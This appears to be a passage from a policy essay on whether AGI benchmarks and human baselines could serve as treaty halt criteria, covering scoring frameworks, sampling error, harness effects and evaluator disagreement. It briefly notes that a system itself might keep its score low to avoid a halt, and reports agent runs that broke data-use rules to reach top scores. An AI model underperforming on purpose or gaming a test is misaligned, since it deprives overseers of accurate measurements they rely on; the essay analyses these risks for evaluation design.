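The examples are also in English and, in places, about American culture. Hendrycks and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adapting the tests to other languages. Translation would work for a physics question, but not for counting the r's in "raspberry" or listing English palindromes. Chinese testers would have to write their own versions of these tasks, and nobody could be sure the two versions were equally hard. If both states used the English version instead, a model trained mainly on Chinese might score lower for reasons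 unrelated to its general ability.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-5's domain scores, in the order of the table, add up as follows:

9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57%

GPT-4's total is 27%. Of the 30-point difference, 13 points come from reasoning and mathematics and 10 from processing images and sound. The version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not process images or sound, so it scored zero in both domains.

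The AGI score is criterion-referenced, as Jolakoski and colleagues point out, meaning that it compares a system with a fixed standard. An IQ instead compares a person with a population whose average is 100 by definition. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 available points, but that does not mean it outperformed 57% of adults or had 57% of an adult's intelligence.

Each domain's score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, where the hardest tasks are at the level of school competitions and undergraduate courses. A later model that proved new theorems would score no higher in that domain. The total score can therefore stay the same while a system becomes much more capable, which is a serious fault in a halt criterion meant to detect superhuman ability.

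A developer could also lower the total by submitting a reduced version. Suppose OpenAI had removed only GPT-5's ability to process images and sound. The model would have lost 4 points for visual processing, 6 for auditory processing and 2 for the parts of working memory that need images. Its score would have fallen to 45% or less, although its text reasoning would have been just as strong.

A model's score also depends on its settings. Hendrycks and colleagues report results for GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which automatically adjusts how long the model thinks before answering. More thinking may help with a hard problem, but any delay counts against the model in the speed tests, where it must be at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. GPT-5 earned only 3 of the 10 points for speed because it was slow with images and sound, though it read, wrote and calculated quickly. A treaty would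 have to specify whether a model must use one setting throughout or may use the best setting for each task.

### The zero for long-term memory storage

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and keep it. A grader might give the system a list of 10 to 20 words, a 3,000-word story, or several faces with names. After what Hendrycks and colleagues call 48 hours' worth of experiences, the grader starts a new session with external tools switched off and asks about the material. For the word list, the system should recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of its answers should be correct. Some tasks have a longer delay, such as remembering after a week, without a reminder, how a user likes to sign emails.

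GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned no points on any of these tasks because using the models does not change them. A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the numerical values it acquires during training. During a session, the model can also use its context window, the material it can process at one time. The next session begins with an empty window and the same weights. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

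Developers can work around a model's lack of lasting memory by putting a whole codebase into a very long context window or letting the model search a database of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Long contexts are expensive, and they work poorly for tasks that build up information over days or weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

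The score could change by up to 10 points depending on what counts as memory and what counts as a workaround. Some AI assistants save notes about a user and insert them into later sessions, which might be enough to pass several of the tasks. The testing rules forbid external tools but give only internet search as an example, so one grader could treat the notes as part of the system while another could treat them as a tool and switch them off. The delay is also hard to define, because software that can hold thousands of conversations at once could go through 48 hours' worth of experiences in a few minutes.

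### From 58% to 57%

When the paper came out, *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, from Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, reported that the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. The current version of the paper gives 57%, with the domain scores in the table above, and does not mention the earlier figure. GPT-4's score is 27% in both.

Neither text explains the change. Many tasks are worth exactly 1 point, so a different judgement on a single task would account for it, as would a small correction to the weights or the addition. A treaty with a 58% cutoff would have triggered a halt under the original total but not under the revised one. A treaty that used the score would therefore have to specify the test version and whether an evaluator could correct a result after announcing it.

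Both scores describe models from 2025 or earlier. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. In September 2026, Jolakoski and colleagues still used GPT-5's results to represent a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time. They grouped eight of the ten domains into a fluid score of 46.7% and a crystallised score of 66%.

The 57% score is therefore a poor guide to how close the systems of late 2026 are to any cutoff. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year because developers still had to solve problems such as invented answers and the lack of continual learning. They have posted no newer scores to show developers' progress since then. A halt criterion would need an evaluator required to score each new model promptly.

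### What 100% would mean as a cutoff

Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, and that a college degree alone does not meet this standard. For example, full marks for induction require a result at the 90th percentile, and full marks for mathematics require competition-level algebra and geometry as well as multivariate calculus.

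Hendrycks and colleagues give no total score for any human, so it is unclear what a typical graduate would score, although few would come close to 100%. A system could outperform most graduates in most domains and still be well short of the cutoff. It could also become dangerous before reaching 100%. The paper lists several kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic.

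A high total also does not show that a system is close to human ability in every respect. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, which would severely limit what it could do. They compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, but they calculate the total by adding the domain scores, so a strong domain can make up for a weak one at any total below 100%. They therefore recommend publishing a system's score in each domain, called its cognitive profile, alongside the total.

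If the threshold is 100%, a system must pass every task, so a strong domain can't make up for a weak one. This solves the problem of the missing memory, but it also lets a single failed task prevent a halt. A system that could plan, reason, remember and do mathematics better than any graduate would score 99% if it could not keep time with a drumbeat. A developer who wanted to keep training larger models could avoid the halt by leaving that fault uncorrected.

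## The people an AI system is compared with

A system's percentile depends on the human baseline, and each of the main frameworks uses a different one. Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. Three of Burnell's co-authors also helped Morris write the Levels of AGI, so the comparison group changed within one company in less than three years.

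### One score, three percentiles

Suppose an AI system scores 64 out of 100 on a test of reading commercial contracts. The table gives invented results for three groups of people who take the same test. Scores in each group follow a bell curve. The university graduates represent Hendrycks's well-educated adult.

| Comparison group | Average score | Standard deviation | Percentile of a score of 64 |
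|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with at least upper secondary education | 50 | 10 | 92nd |
| University graduates | 57 | 9 | 78th |
| People who work with contracts | 70 | 8 | 23rd |

The system scores 14 points (1.4 standard deviations) above the average of the broadest group, ahead of 92% of its members. It scores 6 points below the average of people who work with contracts and outperforms only 23% of them. If a treaty set its cutoff at the 90th percentile, this score would trigger a halt under Google DeepMind's 2026 comparison group but would not even reach Competent on the Levels of AGI. A government with the leading model would therefore prefer a comparison with specialists, while its rival would prefer one with the general public.

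Both choices have a sound scientific reason. Few adults know any organic chemistry, so outperforming most of them at it proves little, while nearly everyone can pay attention or follow a conversation. But skilled adults are harder to write into a treaty, because the parties would need to define "skilled" separately for every task. For translation, they would have to decide whether it means translating for a living or just speaking two languages. Burnell's comparison group is the same for every task, so the parties would need to define it only once.

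### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including the 2025 definition, do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They divide cognition into ten abilities, which they call faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text, such as counting the objects in a picture |
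| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions, including control of a computer |
| Attention | Concentrating on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Keeping information over time, including remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking |
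| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on several of the other eight faculties. The list only partly matches the ten domains of the 2025 definition. For example, it has separate faculties for attention and metacognition but not for mathematics. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They write that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance outside the laboratory.

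The procedure has three stages. In the first, evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay private, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for machines. The format should also vary, because a quirk in one type of question can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability.

In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample because they are interested in the full range of human ability. They limit the sample to adults with a secondary education because real work draws on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

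In the third stage, the evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each of the ten faculties, which gives a cognitive profile. A system might be at the 97th percentile for memory and the 20th for attention. Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns: a system below the median in at least one faculty, a system above the median in all ten, and a system at the 99th percentile in all ten. They do not add up the percentiles or say which pattern would make a system an AGI, so states that adopted the framework would have to choose a cutoff themselves. All the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems.

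Evaluators would still have to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty. They could average the results. Burnell and colleagues also suggest item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. The two methods can rank the same system differently among the same people, so a treaty would have to specify which one to use.

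The framework rates a whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model at its core. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and outsiders may be unable to separate the parts. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback: a better harness makes a model look more intelligent, as if picking up a calculator made a person cleverer. Tools can also change what a test measures, as internet search does in a memory test. Burnell and colleagues leave such cases to be decided separately for each test.

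A cognitive profile also leaves out a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks and how well its behaviour fits human values. Burnell and colleagues consider these tendencies critical for governance but beyond the scope of their paper. Two systems with identical profiles could therefore pose very different dangers.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

Burnell and colleagues considered existing tests too weak to support the framework when they published it. In the post announcing *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google invited outsiders to build better ones through a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data-science contests. The competition covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each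 faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and try them on a range of leading models.

The results came out on 1 June, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the trade site nocode.tech. Eros GenAI won one of the $25,000 prizes for GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Another winner, the blogger zxsimon, writes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that a two-person team entered one test of metacognition and one of executive functions, and won a prize for the latter.

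nocode.tech also reports that users of the forum Hacker News accused a different winner of submitting AI-generated work. The article offers no evidence beyond the forum discussion, and a test could be sound even if a machine wrote the description of it. Still, the accusation illustrates why Burnell and colleagues want independent audits. A treaty's testing office could not adopt a prize-winning test merely because judges had liked it.

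In its announcement, Google asked entrants to design tests but not to recruit a representative sample of people. The competition therefore helped with the first stage of the procedure but not with the human baseline needed to convert a score into a percentile. Google followed it with another test in November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) introduced 544 prompts for checking how dependable language models are, along with another Kaggle hackathon.

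### How many people are enough

Burnell and colleagues ask for a large sample but do not give a number. Statistics can supply one, once the parties decide how much error they will tolerate. Suppose a system outperforms a share p of the n people in a random sample. Each person either does better than the system or does not, so the count behaves like n tosses of a weighted coin. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the share in the sample and the share in the whole population, is

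√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a system that scores at the median of a sample of 100 people, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the true percentile of a system measured at the 50th could be between the 40th and the 60th.

| People in the sample | Standard error at the 50th percentile | At the 90th | At the 99th |
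|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

A ranking at the 99th percentile depends on very few people, even though the errors there look small. In a sample of 1,000, about ten people outperform a system at the 99th percentile, and chance could easily make that seven or thirteen. In a sample of 100, one person separates the 99th percentile from the 98th.

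*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition to solve abstract puzzles, concludes from a human study that people without training can solve every task in the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle set. That is good evidence that the puzzles are fair, but a percentile cutoff would also require knowing how scores are spread across a representative sample. With a sample of only ten people, the standard error at the median would be about 16 percentile points.

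Sampling error matters more when a rule requires a system to reach a threshold in every faculty. Suppose a system truly outperforms 55% of people in all ten faculties, and evaluators recruit a separate sample of 100 people for each. In any single faculty, the system has about an 87% chance of outperforming at least half the sample, but its chance of doing so in all ten is only about a quarter. With 1,000 people per faculty, that chance rises to about 99%. If a treaty ordered a halt once a system reached the median in every faculty, small samples would usually delay the halt. A government that wanted to continue development could cause this delay by keeping the testing budget low.

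The formula also assumes a random sample. People who sign up for paid online studies are not a random sample of adults, and some rush. If careless participants lower the human scores, the system's percentile rises, and recruiting more people of the same kind does not correct this. The system's own scores also vary from run to run, which adds an error separate from the one in the table.

### Why no sample can show that a system beats everyone

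The top of the Levels of AGI scale requires a system to outperform 100% of people. If a system beats everyone in a sample of 1,000, then p is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. The formula breaks down when p is 1, so a standard error of zero doesn't make it certain that the system outperforms everyone in the population.

Suppose instead that a fraction q of the population could beat the system. The chance that a random sample of n people includes none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. If the system beats 1,000 randomly chosen people in a row, evaluators can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.3% of people could beat it. The world has nearly six billion adults, so up to about 17 million of them could still beat the system. With a sample of a million people, that limit would fall to about 17,000.

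Evaluators could look for the best people instead of sampling at random. This works in chess, where Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Evaluators have no equivalent champion to choose for attention or social cognition, because nobody ranks the world's adults on these abilities.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample, but would need further scrutiny because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. They mention a stricter test, in which the system must equal or exceed the best score in the sample, but add that the uncertainty in that best score is hard to quantify.

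The best score also depends on how many people take the test. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like an IQ test, the best score averages about 138 in a sample of 100 people, 149 in a sample of 1,000 and 158 in a sample of 10,000. If the cutoff is the best human score, a state could raise it by about 20 points by asking for a more thorough study, with 10,000 people instead of 100. Negotiators could avoid this by fixing the sample size or using the 99th percentile, but they would then be testing for something short of superintelligence.

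### Whether a test measures the same ability in a machine

A percentile shows where a machine's score falls among human scores. To infer how much of a human ability the machine has, evaluators also need to know that the test works the same way for machines and people.

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI, when they gave the same test to different groups of people. Suppose two pupils are equally good at arithmetic, but one is still learning English. That pupil will probably score lower on a test of word problems written in English. Such a test lacks measurement invariance, the property that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whatever their group. In symbols, measurement invariance is F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of the scores X, ξ is the ability, y is its level and g is the group.

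In an early comparison between AI and people in 2024, Isaac Galatzer-Levy, who later helped write the Google DeepMind framework, and his colleagues gave language models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. Most of the models reached at least the 99.5th percentile for working memory, but models that could process images scored between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles for perceptual reasoning. Tests of working memory include repeating strings of digits, which is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind. A language model has the whole string in its context window, so its high score, though genuine, does not show that it has an unusual amount of the ability that limits people.

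Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that researchers should not read such scores as measurements of human traits unless they first check for invariance. To show how a check works, they use a standard personality questionnaire. They model the answer to each question as

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the trait, λ is the loading (how strongly the answer reflects the trait), α is a constant and ε is noise. If a question works the same way for people and machines, its loading should be similar in both.

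One question asks respondents whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things, which is meant to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 when Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times. The square of a standardised loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation among people but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers. The researchers conclude that the question cannot measure GPT-4's personality, either because it works differently for machines or because open-mindedness is not a meaningful trait for them.

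The experiment is good evidence about that questionnaire but weak evidence about tests of reasoning or memory, whose questions have correct answers, unlike questions about one's own character. GPT-4 is also an old model, and 100 runs of it are not much like 470 different people. Sühr and colleagues themselves call it disputable to treat a single model as a population. They had to leave out 18 questions because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

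In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the results of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the researchers extracted a general factor similar to the one psychologists find in people. They left open whether it reflects intelligence or acquired expertise. Sühr and colleagues argue that scores on different benchmarks may rise together simply because some models are larger and had more training data. A general factor among models also doesn't prove invariance, because that factor could differ from the human one.

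The same problem can arise between two models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that extra training on law would therefore raise a model's average score much more than extra training on chemistry, although nobody would say that studying law makes a model more generally intelligent. If an American and a Chinese company trained their models on different material, the models could get equal scores but have quite different abilities.

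Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models kept roughly the same order, but their accuracy changed considerably. Stable rankings do little to support a treaty cutoff, which depends on the score itself. The rankings are also stable only when the models learn from the same data, a condition that rival states would not meet and people cannot.

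They propose developing tests specifically for AI. This would fix the mismatch with human tests but remove the percentiles, so a treaty could no longer set its cutoff at human level. The parties would have to connect scores to something else they care about, such as success at writing software that breaks into computers. A human test can still serve as a trigger if its scores predict what governments fear, whether or not it measures a human trait. Nobody has yet shown that scores on the ten faculties do this.

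### Whose population a treaty would sample

Burnell and colleagues ask for a demographically representative sample but don't name the country or countries it should represent. Their education rule would admit most adults in the United States but a minority of those in China. About nine in ten American adults have finished secondary school, while China's 2020 census counted about three in ten people, of all ages, with at least an upper secondary education. If people with more schooling do better on the tests, the Chinese sample would score further above its country's average than the American one.

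The parties could pool samples from both countries, but they would have to agree on weights. Suppose a system outperforms 60% of the American sample and 45% of the Chinese one. With equal weights, it outperforms 52.5% of people, which puts it above the median. With weights based on population, roughly 340 million Americans and 1.4 billion Chinese, it outperforms about 48%, which puts it below the median. Both methods are easy to defend, the first because the states are equal parties and the second because it counts every person equally.

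Language affects human scores even on tests that seem to have little to do with it. In 1986 James Stigler and colleagues reported that Chinese speakers could repeat longer strings of digits than English speakers, and attributed the difference largely to Chinese number words being quicker to say. A system that recalled the same number of digits in both languages would therefore rank at a lower percentile among Chinese speakers than among English speakers. The parties could use a separate baseline for each language, but they would then need a rule for a system that reaches the cutoff in only one.

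Even an agreed population is of little use unless each side can see how the other tested it. A treaty could start from the list in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human baseline. A treaty would also need to fix these details in advance, because two teams could report everything honestly and still have tested different kinds of people.

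Human scores also change over time. James Flynn showed in 1984 that Americans' average IQ scores had risen by about 3 points a decade since the 1930s, although scores have since fallen in Norway and some other countries. If that rise continued for 20 years, a system that started at the median would drop to about the 34th percentile of the new population, even if its own performance stayed the same. This change is too slow to matter in the first few years of an agreement. AI could raise human scores much faster, even where the rules forbid people to use it. If people in an online study secretly asked a chatbot for the answers, evaluators would be comparing one AI system with another. To prevent this, evaluators would need to supervise the participants in person.

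The parties could prevent drift by freezing the baseline, so that every later system is compared with the people who took the test in a given year. This works only while the questions stay secret. Once they leak, the evaluators need new questions, for which they have no human scores. Exam boards repeat some old questions in each new paper to put both papers on the same scale. A treaty office could do the same if some of the old questions had not leaked. Otherwise it would have to test a new sample of people in every language, and until it finished, it could not say what percentile a new model had reached.

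## Whether separate evaluators would reach the same result

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, that a single evaluator gave the model on the same day in September 2026. Both are for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. If a treaty had set its cutoff at 90% on this test, only the higher score would have triggered a halt.

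### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The main difference between the two runs was the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. With it, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the context window.

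The two headline scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before it acts. ARC Prize published results for every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
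| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model also did worse at low effort than with the setting switched off. Two evaluators who both used that harness could therefore have got very different scores if the treaty did not fix the effort level.

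An honest evaluator could defend either harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what the model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a worried government would want to know. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, but a treaty would have to specify which one counts.

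The higher score is also harder for a rival to check. ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so a Chinese evaluator would have to rely on an OpenAI feature without being able to inspect its contents. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage mixed up the two harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

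### How much harnesses matter in other tests

Programming tests usually show smaller gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own product, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

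Two papers from October 2026 found weaker harness effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. No harness consistently led on the paper's hard tasks, and an advantage measured with one model did not carry over to another.

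These findings are consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 gap. Harnesses that let a model work normally seem to produce similar scores, but a harness that discards the model's reasoning or connects badly to the test can hide most of the model's ability. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator could make this mistake in good faith, and a foreign evaluator is probably the most likely to make it, because it knows the model least.

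### Chance variation between identical runs

Even with the harness fixed, the same model's score varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations.

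Scores varied between runs even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should remove randomness by making the model always pick the most probable next word. One model averaged 22.3% at this setting, but its single runs ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they process requests in parallel, and a tiny difference can change one word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then followed different strategies.

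Total scores vary less between runs than results on single tasks, because many of the changes cancel out. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail when the same model ran twice at temperature zero. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one configuration five times and got inconsistent results on half of its 32 test points, but the total had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures how well AI agents speed up software, repeated its test three times for eight agents. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the ranking barely changed.

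Repeating a test reduces this kind of error but can be expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point difference about 36. Tests with few tasks need more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, running six agent-model combinations 52 times each. When they compared two combinations using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

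These experiments mostly used the same computers, but two national laboratories would use different ones. Anthropic found that strict memory limits can end an otherwise successful attempt if a program briefly needs more memory than it is allowed. According to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's work, the choice of company hosting a model causes the largest swings in its scores. A treaty would therefore have to specify the hosting and hardware as well as the questions.

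### Prompts, effort and retries

The wording of a prompt can matter even on simple question-and-answer tests. The Decoder reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% in Epoch AI's tests, depending on its configuration, which can include the prompt and settings such as temperature. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues asked models the same science questions both politely and as commands. The wording had a large effect on some questions, but the differences mostly cancelled out over the whole set. Epoch AI finds that prompts have a larger effect on tests in which a model carries out long tasks with tools.

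Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to bring out a model's ability. In July 2026 OpenAI's engineers thought GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 was suspiciously low, so they examined its failed attempts. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they preserved the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

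An evaluator without that knowledge of the model would have reported 13.3% and had no reason to doubt it. The engineers who know a model best usually work for its developer, and a halt criterion may give the developer, or even the system itself, a reason to keep the score low.

The rule on retries can have a similar effect. Bjarnason and colleagues report that the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. A government worried about cyberattacks would probably count a task as solved after one success, since an attacker can keep trying. A company that wanted a reliable programmer would care more about whether the model succeeds every time. If the cutoff were 50%, DeepSWE-preview would trigger a halt under the first rule but not under the second.

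### Leaked and faulty questions

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues tested whether models had memorised a benchmark during training. They gave models a description of a software bug and asked which file contained it, without showing them the project's files. The best model named the right file 76% of the time for projects in SWE-bench Verified, but no model exceeded 53% for projects outside the benchmark. Some of the gap could have other causes, such as the fame of the projects, but it suggests that the models had memorised parts of the benchmark. If so, an evaluator who used the public questions would report a higher score than one who wrote new ones.

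A model can also find a shortcut during the test itself. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, including the seven with the highest scores. The best score was 0.829 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.770 with those ten runs excluded. The researchers found the violations by tracing how each program used the data and reading every suspicious case. A second evaluator who looked only at the scores would have reported 0.829.

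Errors are common even in tests that experts write. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point. Two evaluators could therefore report different scores for identical answers if one used the original set and the other used the corrected set.

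The hardest tier has so few problems that each is worth more than 2 points. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives Astra's result on that tier as 97.6%, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives it as 98%. A treaty with a cutoff of 98% would need a rule on rounding.

The scoring software can have faults too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses supplied a different version of a programming tool than the automatic grader used. In 13 attempts, the model rebuilt part of a program with the harness's version, and the grader then crashed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2025 finding that flaws in a benchmark's tasks or scoring can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

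### Human and automatic graders

Human graders can catch faults that automatic tests miss, but they also disagree with one another. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. It concluded that maintainers would reject many solutions that pass the automatic tests. A state that relied on the automatic tests would therefore report a higher score than one that relied on maintainers. The four reviewers covered only 95 of the 500 problems, and another group might set a stricter or looser standard.

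Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI measured disagreement among graders in *GDPval* (2025), a test built from the work of 44 occupations. Experts compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Two experts agreed on 71% of the comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts on 66%. Replacing the experts with software would therefore make grading cheaper and only slightly less reliable, but neither figure is high enough to settle a close case between rivals. The 2025 CHC-based definition would face the same problem because many of its points depend on a grader's judgement.

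Evaluators agree more on tests with fixed answers. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, with the scores from its own runs. Most matched closely, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. This is the best evidence that separate evaluators can agree, but it comes from a simple test at a time when developers wanted high scores.

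### What a 3-point error does near a cutoff

Psychologists describe a test's random error with the standard error of measurement. It is the typical distance between someone's score on one occasion and their true score, meaning the average they would get over many repetitions. People remember questions and get tired, so psychologists usually estimate this error from a group's results:

SEM = σ√(1 − r)

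Here σ is the standard deviation of scores in the group, and r is the test's reliability, from 0 to 1. For an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.96, the error is 15 × √0.04 = 3 points. Evaluators can measure the error in an AI system's score more directly by restarting the same model and retesting it many times. Its true score in this sense still depends on the test conditions, so GPT-6 Astra has a different true score in each harness.

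Suppose the cutoff is 90 and the error is 3 points, which is near the top of the range *Accelerate Bench* found. A model with a true score of 88 is 2 points short, as in the Common Test example. An evaluator would report that it had reached the cutoff about 25% of the time, and two evaluators would disagree about 38% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The table gives the figures for other true scores.

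| True score | Chance that one evaluator reports 90 or more | Chance that two evaluators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 2% | 4% |
| 86 | 9% | 17% |
| 88 | 25% | 38% |
| 90 | 50% | 50% |
| 92 | 75% | 38% |
| 94 | 91% | 17% |
| 96 | 98% | 4% |

Evaluators rarely disagree about a model that scores more than 6 points from the cutoff. But a model that improves gradually has to score within 6 points of the cutoff before crossing it, so the parties should expect at least one disputed result.

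A halting policy would also need a rule for when the two evaluators disagree. If one report of a crossing is enough, a model with a true score of 88 triggers a halt 44% of the time. If both evaluators must report a crossing, that figure drops to 6%, but a model with a true score of 92 then fails to trigger a halt 44% of the time. Adding a margin to the cutoff, called a guard band, would reduce false alarms but cause more missed crossings.

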